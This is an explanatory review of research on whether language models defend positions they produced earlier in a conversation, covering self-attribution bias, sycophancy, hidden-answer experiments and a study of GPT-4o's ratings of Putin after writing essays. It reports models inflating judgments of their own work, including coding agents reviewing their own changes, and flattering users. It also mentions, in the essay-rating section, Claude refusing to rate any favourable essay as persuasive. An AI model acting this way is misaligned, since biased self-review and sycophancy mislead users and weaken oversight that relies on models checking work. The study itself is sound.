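# Do language models defend positions they helped build earlier in a conversation?

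## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the text a model continues in a conversation includes its own earlier replies. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model that helped build a position, such as a plan or a piece of code, later judges it more favourably than it deserves. The answer matters because people now routinely ask a model to check work it has just produced. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents, which write software and then review their own proposed changes.

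### What the model reads

The model itself keeps no memory between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as "stateless", which means the developer's application sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI describes its own requests in the same way. Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still processes all the earlier text for each reply, and OpenAI charges for that text as input each time.

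Before the text reaches the model, software turns the conversation into one long sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the manual for a widely used open-source library, explains that special markers show where each message from the user or the model begins. The model produces its reply by continuing the sequence after the last marker. Each message is called a turn, and everything the model reads when it produces a reply is its context.

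Apart from style, the marker on a turn is the only sign of who wrote it, and it can be wrong. Anthropic tells developers in its guide that earlier model turns need not have come from Claude and that developers can write them. Most of the experiments on this question rely on this ability to change the conversation. An experimenter can delete a reply, attribute it to the user, or insert one that the model never gave.

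*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long conversations, uses q for the user's messages and r for the model's replies. The history at turn t is hₜ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ). Leaving aside extras such as retrieved documents, the model draws its next reply from a probability distribution that depends on this history, π(rₜ | hₜ). Because the history includes the model's earlier replies, they can influence later ones. The dispute is over whether they have extra influence because they are marked as the model's own.

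A model's context may not include everything it wrote earlier in the conversation. Context length is limited, and Li and colleagues note that long conversations may need to be cut or summarised. Many current models also write private reasoning before they reply, and whether that reasoning stays in the context on later turns depends on the set-up. If it doesn't, the context contains the model's earlier conclusion without the reasoning that led to it.

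### A business plan after twenty turns

In a hypothetical case, a user wants to start a bicycle-repair service that visits office car parks in a van. The user and the model develop the idea over twenty turns, ten from each side. The model suggests that employers pay a monthly fee instead of cyclists paying per repair. The user likes this and supplies the headcounts of three nearby firms. The model guesses that one employee in eight will use the service and builds a cash-flow forecast on that guess. The user asks about adding a second van in the second year, and the model writes a paragraph in favour. Then the user asks whether the plan is sound, and the model says it is.

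A model may endorse a plan it helped develop because the plan is good. Twenty turns of revision should improve a plan, and endorsing the improved version is not an error.

It may also give that answer because the context contains several pages of reasons for the van and almost nothing about what else the user could do with the money. This is the content effect, in which text in the context pulls later answers in its direction, whoever wrote it. In anchoring, a closely related effect, an early value shifts later judgments towards itself, whatever its source. The guess of one in eight, for example, might shift every later estimate.

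The user has put savings and evenings into the project and has made that clear. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in the usual way, as a model aligning its response with what the user believes, or seems to believe, even when the belief is illogical or false.

The remaining explanation, and the one this research investigates, is that the model may favour the employer fee and the second van because the arguments for them appear in the conversation as its own earlier output. This is the commitment effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) distinguishes it from sycophancy because the influence comes from the model's own earlier answer, and nobody has asked the model to be consistent. Methods that detect or suppress a user's influence therefore do not directly apply.

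In a jointly built plan, these last three pressures increase together. The model first suggested the employer fee. The user adopted it enthusiastically and added figures, which the model then built on. By the end, both had written about the idea at length, and the user was pleased with it. Even a closer reading of the transcript can't show which pressure led the model to say yes.

Even in a one-line exchange, a user who writes "I think that's wrong, it's Hopper" both takes a stance and puts the word "Hopper" into the context, which makes the effects of the two hard to distinguish. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested them separately by having the user re-ask, agree or object, with or without naming an answer. Most of the effect on the models came from the named answer. Tran used small open models and short factual questions, so the result may not carry over to business plans. Still, it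 suggests that some apparent deference to a user is a response to the answer the user names.

### Four comparisons

Researchers can test this by asking a model to judge the same plan in two versions of a conversation. The plan's merits cannot explain a difference between the two verdicts, because the plan does not change.

| What the experimenter changes | What a difference rules out | What could still explain it |
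|---|---|---|
| The earlier reply is visible or hidden | That the model would have judged the same way without it | Content effect, commitment effect |
| The same text stands in a user turn or a model turn | That the words alone did the work | Commitment effect, sycophancy towards the user version |
| The prompt attributes the text to the model or to someone else | That the words alone did the work | Commitment effect, trust in one source over another |
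| The question comes in the same conversation or in a fresh session | That the plan alone determined the verdict | Nearly everything else in the conversation |

Hiding one of the model's earlier replies is the crudest of these tests. If the model's support for the second van falls when it is asked again without its paragraph on that van, the paragraph affected its answer. But the deletion removed the arguments as well as the model's authorship of them, and a human consultant's paragraph might have had just as much effect.

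Moving the paragraph into a user turn keeps every word the same, which controls for the content effect, but it also makes the paragraph look like the user's opinion. If authorship adds ten points to the model's rating in the assistant-turn version and sycophancy adds ten in the user-turn version, the experimenter will see no difference and wrongly conclude that there is no commitment effect. Khullar and colleagues partly guard against this. Their baseline presents the work in a user turn of a new conversation, by default with no stated author and in some variants with a note that another AI or a human produced it.

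An experiment can also vary attribution by changing only a few words. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded each model's position on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale, and then picked a position the model had not preferred. They told the model that this position was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. The version with another AI is the most useful because it gives the model no user to please.

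*Who Flips?* (2026) applied the same idea to arguments. It showed models a counterargument to their current answer, either anonymously or with a clause stating that they had produced it in an earlier session. In this design, a model that favours its own output is *more* likely to change its answer. A commitment effect therefore differs from stubbornness, because it favours whatever is attributed to the model, which may not be its current answer.

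A model told "You wrote this" might take the label as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Khullar and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit attribution, where the prompt names the author, from implicit attribution, where the work simply appears in an earlier model turn. They use the term self-attribution bias only when a model rates the same work more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

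Experiments also independently vary whether the model actually wrote the text it judges. In an on-policy test, the model judges text it has just generated. In an off-policy test, the experimenter plants text from elsewhere. Planting gives more control because every model sees identical words. But if a model recognises its own writing, planted text will understate the effect, and a developer who tests on it will overestimate how well the model judges its own work.

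In the last comparison, the one an ordinary user can make, the user pastes the plan into a fresh session (a new conversation with the same model, without the earlier exchange) and asks the model to judge it. This comparison changes the most at once. It removes the user's enthusiasm, the pages of argument and the markers of authorship, but also any useful information the user mentioned along the way, such as the fact that one of the three firms has already agreed to sign. If the verdict is harsher in the fresh session, the reason could be that the model is less biased or just that it has less information.

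A fresh session also does not remove self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour text that it or a similar model wrote, even when nobody names the author. Khullar and colleagues point out that this can be innocent, since a stronger model may pick its own answers because they are better. But quality cannot explain a difference in judgment when the text stays the same and only the attribution changes.

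### What counts as defending

"Defending" a position is shorthand for several things that researchers measure, and they do not always move together.

The simplest measure is whether the model changes its answer, but it is also the easiest to misread. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* describes one recent method that treats a model's first response as its real assessment and attributes any later change to sycophancy. This method counts correcting a mistake as sycophancy, but not sticking to one. Tran avoids this problem by counting changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. That requires questions with known answers, so it doesn't work for the bicycle plan.

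Measuring a model's confidence reveals shifts that don't appear in its visible answer. For most of their models, Wang and Koch record the probability of each digit from 1 to 7 at the point where the model gives its answer. They count the model as committed when the planted position has a higher probability than the position it originally preferred. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. These measures are not interchangeable, as Tran found when four confidence measures gave conflicting results on the same transcripts.

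A test can also record the model's ratings, such as the 0-to-10 scales for correctness and risk that Khullar and colleagues use, or count the errors it finds. The errors probably matter most to the owner of the bicycle business. A model could give the plan six out of ten and still not mention that the figure of one employee in eight has no source. A test that counts errors needs both the share of real errors that the model reports and the share of its reported errors that are real, because a model that objects to everything will report every real error.

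### The human experiments behind them

Many of these designs come from psychology. The best-known source is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict and may change an opinion to relieve it. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who were paid one dollar later rated the tasks +1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid twenty dollars and −0.45 for a group that didn't tell the lie. According to the theory, twenty dollars was enough to justify the lie but one dollar was not, so the students who got one dollar could relieve the conflict by raising their opinion of the tasks.

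The same paper opens with earlier work by Janis and King that is closer to the question about models. In these 1950s studies, people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved further towards that view than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. This comparison distinguishes a commitment effect from a content effect.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view shifted their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. Whether they felt free to refuse made no significant difference, although dissonance theory predicts that it should. Because the neutral writers never had to think of arguments for the view they disagreed with, the result doesn't show how much of the shift came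 from authorship and how much from the arguments themselves.

Staw's 1976 work on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one started it, has replicated less well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry on Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed replication, the 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. The human evidence is therefore a weak reason to expect models to escalate.

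Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to be more confident in an option, and less willing to abandon it, because one chose it. Its best-known form affects memory. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to choose between two job candidates, roommates or blind dates, and later to recall which features belonged to which option. The students attributed more of the good features to the option they had chosen, including some that neither option had.

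Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested the human equivalent of a planted turn. A week after participants had made their choices, the experimenters falsely reminded some of them that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Their memories favoured the option they now believed they had chosen.

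## Showing or hiding a model's first answer

Researchers can erase a language model's first answer by editing its context, then ask the question again. Psychologists can't do this with people, although Henkel and Mather could give people a false memory of a choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind and University College London, used this method to look for choice-supportive bias in models. They asked a model a question and then asked it again, with its first answer either visible or erased.

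### The two-turn test

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The first message named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, which made the task hard enough that the model got about three-quarters of the questions right.

The second prompt repeated this exchange and added advice from another language model, which the researchers had invented. The prompt described this adviser as having learned from the same data and gave its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or gave no answer (the neutral condition). In half the conditions, the model's own turn still read "My answer is b". In the other half, it read "My answer is xx", and the user's message explained the replacement. Every version of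 the prompt ended by telling the model that it could change its original answer.

That makes 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" instead of asking how confident it was. They used 40,000 separate questions to rescale these probabilities so that they matched the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. They then tracked the model's confidence in its first choice, even if it later switched. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that confidence calculated this way distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model reports when asked.

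### What a visible answer does

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed in 39.2% of trials with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. It never changed a visible answer after neutral or supportive advice.

Open-mindedness explains only part of the higher rate with the answer hidden. A model that can't see its first answer has to answer afresh, and it may pick the other option because its output is partly random or because the wording of the prompt has changed. The averages imply that about one answer in eight changed in this way under neutral advice. On a harder version of the task, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 35.2%, compared with 0.7% when the answer was visible. Some of the gap therefore exists because seeing the first answer prevents random switches, which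 isn't a fault.

The confidence results are harder to justify. Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under neutral advice, the model's average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal value when the answer was hidden and 0.210 too high when it was visible. Nothing in the conversation supported the increase, because the model had produced "b" from knowledge it still had, and rereading "b" added no information about Ban Pa Sak.

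The model still switched more often when the advice had a higher stated accuracy, and this effect was about equally strong whether or not its first answer was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test on four other models, with fewer questions. Gemma 3 27B, a larger version, changed its answer against opposing advice in 39.2% of trials with the answer visible and 73.8% with it hidden. The figures for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were 36.2% and 81.8%. GPT-4o usually changed its answer in both conditions (83.8% and 87.9%), although its confidence rose by 0.14 when it could see its answer. A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly, switching more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

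### Three control experiments

A visible first answer might affect the final one only because the model copies the letter without rereading the question. To check, the researchers used a task that Gemma always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, whereas a model that was only copying would have kept both equally often.

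This rules out copying regardless of the question, at least on an easy task. It is weaker evidence about the latitude questions, because a model could correct an obvious error and still repeat its earlier letter when it is unsure. The confidence measure doesn't settle this either, because it is calculated from the probabilities of the letters. Anything that makes the model more likely to repeat "b" also raises its measured confidence in "b".

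The second control tested whether the effect arises because models trust text in the context more than knowledge stored during training. In the main task, the first answer was in the context but the city's latitude was not. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them, with their latitudes, into the prompt, so that the context contained both the answer and the evidence for it. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, a gap of 16 points compared with 19 in the main experiment. The paper is inconsistent about whether the effect shrank. The main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, while a caption in the supplement calls the bias significantly lower. Either way, most of the effect remained, so greater trust in context than in stored knowledge can't be the main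 cause.

In the third control, which is the most important for the commitment effect, the first answer stayed visible, but the prompt attributed it to another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, as Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

This is strong evidence against ordinary anchoring, and against the idea that the model just repeats whatever letter it sees, because the same letter had no measurable effect when the prompt attributed it to another model. It also makes Gemma's behaviour look worse. Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer, which added nothing to what it already knew, but none to the other model's answer, which deserved some weight as a second opinion.

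The new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, a warning the model never received about its own answers. Some of the difference could therefore come from distrust of an unfamiliar source. Experiments that keep the answer fixed and move it between turns avoid this problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports one such experiment, which found higher confidence in answers placed in the model's own turn for six open models and GPT-5.2.

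Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, in which the visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. The controls fit this account, but they show only that the effect depends on the source given for the answer in the prompt, and "drive" is a psychological description of a pattern in the outputs.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

Hiding the model's first answer does not make it weigh advice properly, so the visible answer is not the only problem. Researchers can calculate the size of the model's error from the adviser's stated accuracy.

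Suppose a model thinks its first answer has probability p of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability q recommends the other option. If the first answer is right, the adviser must have made a mistake, which has probability 1 − q. If the first answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which has probability q. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the new probability that the first answer is right:

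p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The chance that the model is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so it should be less sure of its answer but keep it.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. In this example the correct drop is 0.17, so Gemma's would be about 0.43, taking confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 and making the other option the favored one. The ratio is an average over many trials, so it doesn't predict any single answer. When the advice was supportive, Gemma's confidence changed by almost the correct amount. If the same adviser agreed with the model, confidence should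 rise from 0.80 to 0.90, and Gemma's average ratio of 1.095 would take it to 0.91.

The confidence levels at which the model switched show the same problem. According to the formula, a model should abandon its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The researchers ran 10,000 questions per condition to find the confidence level at which Gemma switched half the time when its answer was hidden.

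| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is correct | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance, and the prompt included this information. Gemma still usually gave up answers in which it had a confidence of 0.70. When its confidence was above the threshold, its switching rate dropped steeply, so it tended either to take the advice or to disregard it.

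People also depart from Bayes' rule when they take advice. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021), participants tended either to ignore advice or to accept it outright, which resembles Gemma's steep threshold. But people usually err in the opposite direction from Gemma. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reviews literature showing that people often move only part of the way toward the advice they hear.

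Sycophancy, which training on human approval can encourage, might explain the model's error. Kumaran and colleagues think it is at most a partial explanation, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. Their argument holds only if sycophancy works the same way in both cases. A model might have learned that people who object usually want a different answer, and that people who agree want nothing in particular.

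### Two errors that partly cancel

Gemma still overreacts to advice when its first answer is visible. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, the researchers found that its confidence moved 2.0 times as far as it should. In the earlier example, confidence would fall by about 0.34 because of the advice and rise by 0.21 because the answer is visible, ending at about 0.67. This is close to the correct figure of 0.63 because the two errors are in opposite directions.

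The averages show the same pattern. The next table gives the gap between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
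| Supportive | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Supportive | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

So hiding a model's first answer removes the stubbornness but shows that the model overreacts to opposing advice. When the answer was visible, both Gemma models' confidence after opposing advice was much closer to the correct level. GPT-4o overreacted so strongly that the boost in confidence from seeing its answer barely helped.

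This matters to anyone who deletes a model's earlier reply to get a fairer second opinion. If the owner of the bicycle-repair business deletes the model's paragraph supporting the second van and asks again, the new verdict may well be fairer. But if the owner also mentions that an accountant opposes the van, the model may now drop a good idea because one person objected. These results suggest it would be safer to ask for the new verdict first and mention the accountant afterwards.

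### Later models and open questions

The experiment is narrow because each answer was a single letter, each question had a right answer, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kumaran and colleagues went somewhat beyond questions about latitude. They fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's choices on multiple-choice maths problems. The researchers left free-form answers to future work.

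*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole design on current models, but several later studies test parts of it.

*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, comes closest to the hidden-answer condition. In cases where a model had settled on a wrong answer and had evidence that conflicted with it, the experimenters removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context. This reduced how often Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong answer, by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points respectively. But the share of puzzles they solved rose only slightly, so they mostly replaced the abandoned answers with other wrong ones. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors on puzzles where the model had been right. The samples were small, with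 60 and 44 wrong answers. The experimenters also removed the reasoning along with the answer, so the effect may have had little to do with the models having written the answer themselves.

Tang and Lin (2026) provide the best later evidence of the oversensitivity in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage that contained the evidence. After a model answered, another assistant, described in the prompt as a specialist, gave the opposite answer without reasons. All five models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

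Tang and Lin also explain why a little oversensitivity lowers accuracy so much. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, revising answers raises accuracy only when the model changes wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as correct ones. At 90% accuracy, that means more than nine times as often. In one of their tests, where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers correct. It fixed 70.0% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

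The overreaction is not inherent to language models, since its size varies among newer ones. On a smaller set of 250 questions, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8, while Claude-Opus-4.8 hardly ever reversed its answer and lost nothing. Tang and Lin never compared showing the first answer with hiding it, so their results can't show whether Claude-Opus-4.8 weighs advice well or keeps its first answer because that answer is visible.

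A model can also fail to change its answer when it should. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which a new fact weakens an earlier conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of these facts as weakening the conclusion but answered the question about the conclusion correctly only 20.3% of the time. The adviser in the latitude test gave only a verdict, whereas these models received facts and had to work out what followed. Overreaction to someone else's verdict may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles evidence.

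Even the finding that models respond to an adviser's accuracy may not carry over to other settings. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models decide whether to consult an expert before answering. When consulting carried no score penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for help by at least 42 percentage points in every model. The largest increase was 5.6 points, and four models asked slightly less often.

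The latitude test also lacks the many arguments found in a jointly written plan. Gemma reread only the letter of its first answer and became more confident in it. Because a letter contains no reasons that could persuade anyone, the test is good at detecting an effect of authorship, but it can't show what happens when a model rereads several paragraphs of its own arguments for a position.

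## Writing a persuasive essay and then rating its subject

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked what it thought of him with the essay still in the conversation. Its ratings shifted toward the side it had argued, and they shifted further when the prompt had said it could choose which side to argue. The researchers concluded from this larger shift that the model has something that works like a human self. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2025 and a commentary rejecting that conclusion in August.

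### The two studies

The design comes from experiments in which people wrote essays against their own views. For Study 1, in October 2024, the researchers ran 150 conversations with GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website. They requested 50 essays supporting Putin, 50 opposing him, and 50 about the normal distribution (the bell curve) as a control. They told GPT-4o it could "freely choose" which kind of Putin essay to write, but added that they already had some of one kind and needed more of the other.

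In the next message, the researchers introduced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay but to give its "true perceptions" of Putin. GPT-4o then rated him on four seven-point scales, covering how good a leader he is, how good he is for Russia, how well his economic policies have worked, and how visionary he is. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next. They had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings varied between days and accounts, so they always ran one conversation of each type together.

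The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The mean score was 1.04 after an essay supporting Putin, 0.00 after the control essay, and −1.03 after an essay opposing him.

Study 2 used 900 conversations. In half of them, the prompt still offered GPT-4o a choice. In the other half, the prompt ordered it to write a particular essay and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist".

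| | Ordered to write the essay | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score after an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Mean score after the control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean score after an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between essays for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Cohen's d for that gap | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Offering a choice strengthened the effect of the favourable and hostile essays about equally. It raised the mean by about 0.4 after the favourable essays, lowered it by about 0.17 after the hostile ones, and raised it by about 0.1 after the control essay. Measured from the control, it therefore added about 0.28 to the shift in each direction.

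### How large the shift was

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the group means, and s is their pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2). In Study 1, the means of the two Putin groups differed by 2.07 and s was 0.55, so d was 3.8. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, Putin's score in a randomly chosen conversation with a favourable essay would be higher than his score in a randomly chosen one with a hostile essay more than 99 times out of 100.

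Lehr and colleagues stress that these effects are far larger than those in human studies, but the comparison is misleading. Ratings in a human study vary because people disagree about Putin, whereas the spread here comes from running one model many times. A model that gives nearly the same answer on every run will produce a huge d from a modest shift. In one of the researchers' pilot studies, with 15 conversations per group, d for Putin's impact on Russia was 5.9 under orders and 18.8 with a choice, although the gap in ratings between the essays grew only from 2.4 points to 2.9.

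The shifts are still substantial in points. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o had a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after a favourable essay than after a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. These shifts are especially large for a model that had just been told to disregard the essay.

In the table, the gap in ratings between the two essays was three-quarters as large when the model was told which essay to write as when it had a choice. The dispute about selfhood concerns the remaining quarter, which depends on choice.

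### From free choice to a self

Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay alone might explain Study 1, since a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. They call this a "context window effect", which is another name for the content effect. They argue that such an effect should be the same size whether or not the model chose to write the essay, but in Study 2 the essay's effect was larger when the model had a choice. The essays written by choice were not noticeably better, so their quality can't explain the difference. Free choice also increases this kind of attitude change in people, and the usual theories explain that through a person's sense of self. The researchers infer that GPT-4o has something that functions like that sense, though they say that this is probably mimicry and no evidence of consciousness.

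The claim that a content effect can't depend on choice is the weakest part of this argument. When GPT-4o rates Putin, its context contains both the essay and the message that requested it, so changing that message can affect the rating, as changing any other part of the text can. The two messages also differed in more than the offer of a choice. The one that offered a choice asked for a case for Putin being "either a good or a bad leader" and explained why the researchers needed one kind of essay. The one that gave an order mentioned only one side, gave no such reason and was insistent.

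A favourable essay about Putin is better evidence of the writer's opinion if the writer chose that side than if someone insisted on it. A stranger guessing the writer's rating of Putin from the transcript would take this into account. A model trained to continue text plausibly could do the same when predicting the assistant's rating, and its ratings would then shift more after a chosen essay, even without any drive to be consistent.

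Lehr and colleagues could reply that an inference about "what I think" is what they mean by a functional self. One theory they cite is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do. An experiment could separate the two accounts by telling the model that someone else wrote the essay, having either chosen the side or been assigned it, and asking the model to predict that person's rating of Putin. If choice affected these predictions as much as it affected the model's own ratings, a self would not be needed to explain the effect. Study 2 had no condition in which someone else wrote the essay.

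The evidence on essay quality is better, though indirect. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for how highly the writer seemed to think of Putin, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying its argument would be to a reader who already agreed. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the extra gap in the choice condition only from 0.56 to 0.53. Claude also rated the hostile essays written by choice as very slightly less hostile than those written under orders, yet GPT-4o rated Putin lower after writing the ones it chose to write.

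The researchers had wanted to measure persuasiveness directly, but Claude refused to call any favourable essay persuasive, so they measured satisfaction instead. They could have moved essays between conditions, so that GPT-4o reread an essay it had chosen to write, placed under a prompt ordering it to write that essay. The essay would then be identical in both conditions, and nobody would need to rate it.

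In the 39-laboratory replication by Vaidis and colleagues, freedom to refuse made no significant difference to how far people's attitudes moved. If choice doesn't reliably increase the effect in people, finding that it does in GPT-4o is weak evidence of a humanlike mechanism.

Dissonance also requires a conflict, and GPT-4o's ratings shifted without one. In the pilot on Putin's impact on Russia, GPT-4o rated his impact about 3 ("slightly negative") after the control essay and about 2 ("somewhat negative") after a hostile essay. The control rating was already negative, so the hostile essay did not conflict with it. A content effect predicts this shift, and self-perception might too, but classic dissonance theory does not. Lehr and colleagues nevertheless changed the title from "cognitive consistency" in the preprint to "cognitive dissonance" in the published paper.

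### What the pilots found

The researchers ran twelve pilots before or alongside the main work and describe them in the supplement. In the first ten, GPT-4o always rated the leader higher after writing a favourable essay than after writing a hostile one. The effect of choice was less consistent.

The effect appeared in the first two pilots, though it was clear only for hostile essays. The third was inconclusive, partly because ChatGPT's memory feature turned on automatically in one control condition but not the other. The researchers also suspected that OpenAI had updated the model. A fourth pilot, about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, found no significant effect of choice in 120 conversations.

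They then strengthened the manipulation by asking GPT-4o, after the essay, to agree that it had "freely chosen" to write it, or that it had not. By their count, choice made a significant difference in four of the next five pilots, including one about Xi and one about Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, the president of Egypt. Harvard's article describes the work on Xi and El-Sisi as confirming the result. But the preprint's pilots on these leaders had only 80 to 120 conversations each, and the two with clear effects of choice both used the extra question. That question adds a turn in which the model writes that it chose freely, so it changes the context again.

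Study 2 is much larger than any pilot, and the researchers registered its plan in advance, so it gives good evidence that this particular wording affected GPT-4o in late 2024. The pilots suggest that a different question or model version might not give the same result.

The researchers added the instruction to ignore the essay late in the design. They worried that GPT-4o would take a demand for a favourable essay as a sign that they liked Putin, and would rate him highly to please them. They suspected that this happened more when the model was ordered to write the essay, which hid some of the effect of choice. But the instruction may not work equally well in both conditions. The model might more easily disregard an essay it was forced to write than one it supposedly chose, which would widen the gap between the conditions for a reason unrelated to dissonance.

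### The commentary and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o has to write the essay itself for its ratings to follow it. They repeated Study 1 three times, with essays for and against Putin. GPT-4o wrote the essay in half the conditions, and the user's message supplied it in the other half. They ran the first version through the chat interface and the second through OpenAI's developer interface. In the third, they put the whole exchange into one continuous text, with a tag naming the model or the user as author. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the essay in every condition.

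This shows that an essay can change the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it, which is a serious problem for any interpretation of Study 1 as dissonance. The finding doesn't address Study 2, because Cummins and colleagues never varied whether the model was offered a choice.

It also doesn't show that authorship makes no difference. The essay had an effect in every condition, but the effect may have been larger when the model wrote the essay, and the commentary's text gives no effect sizes to compare. Even if the effects were equal, commitment could explain the effect when the model wrote the essay, and equally strong sycophancy could explain it when the user supplied the essay.

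The commentary's claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is too strong. The context also marks who wrote what, and in the latitude test a visible answer influenced Gemma only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

Cummins and colleagues also object that "context window effect" is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context. The phrase describes how any such effect comes about but doesn't explain why this one does. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can change a model's output dramatically, and that Lehr and colleagues give no reason to think offering the model a choice is different.

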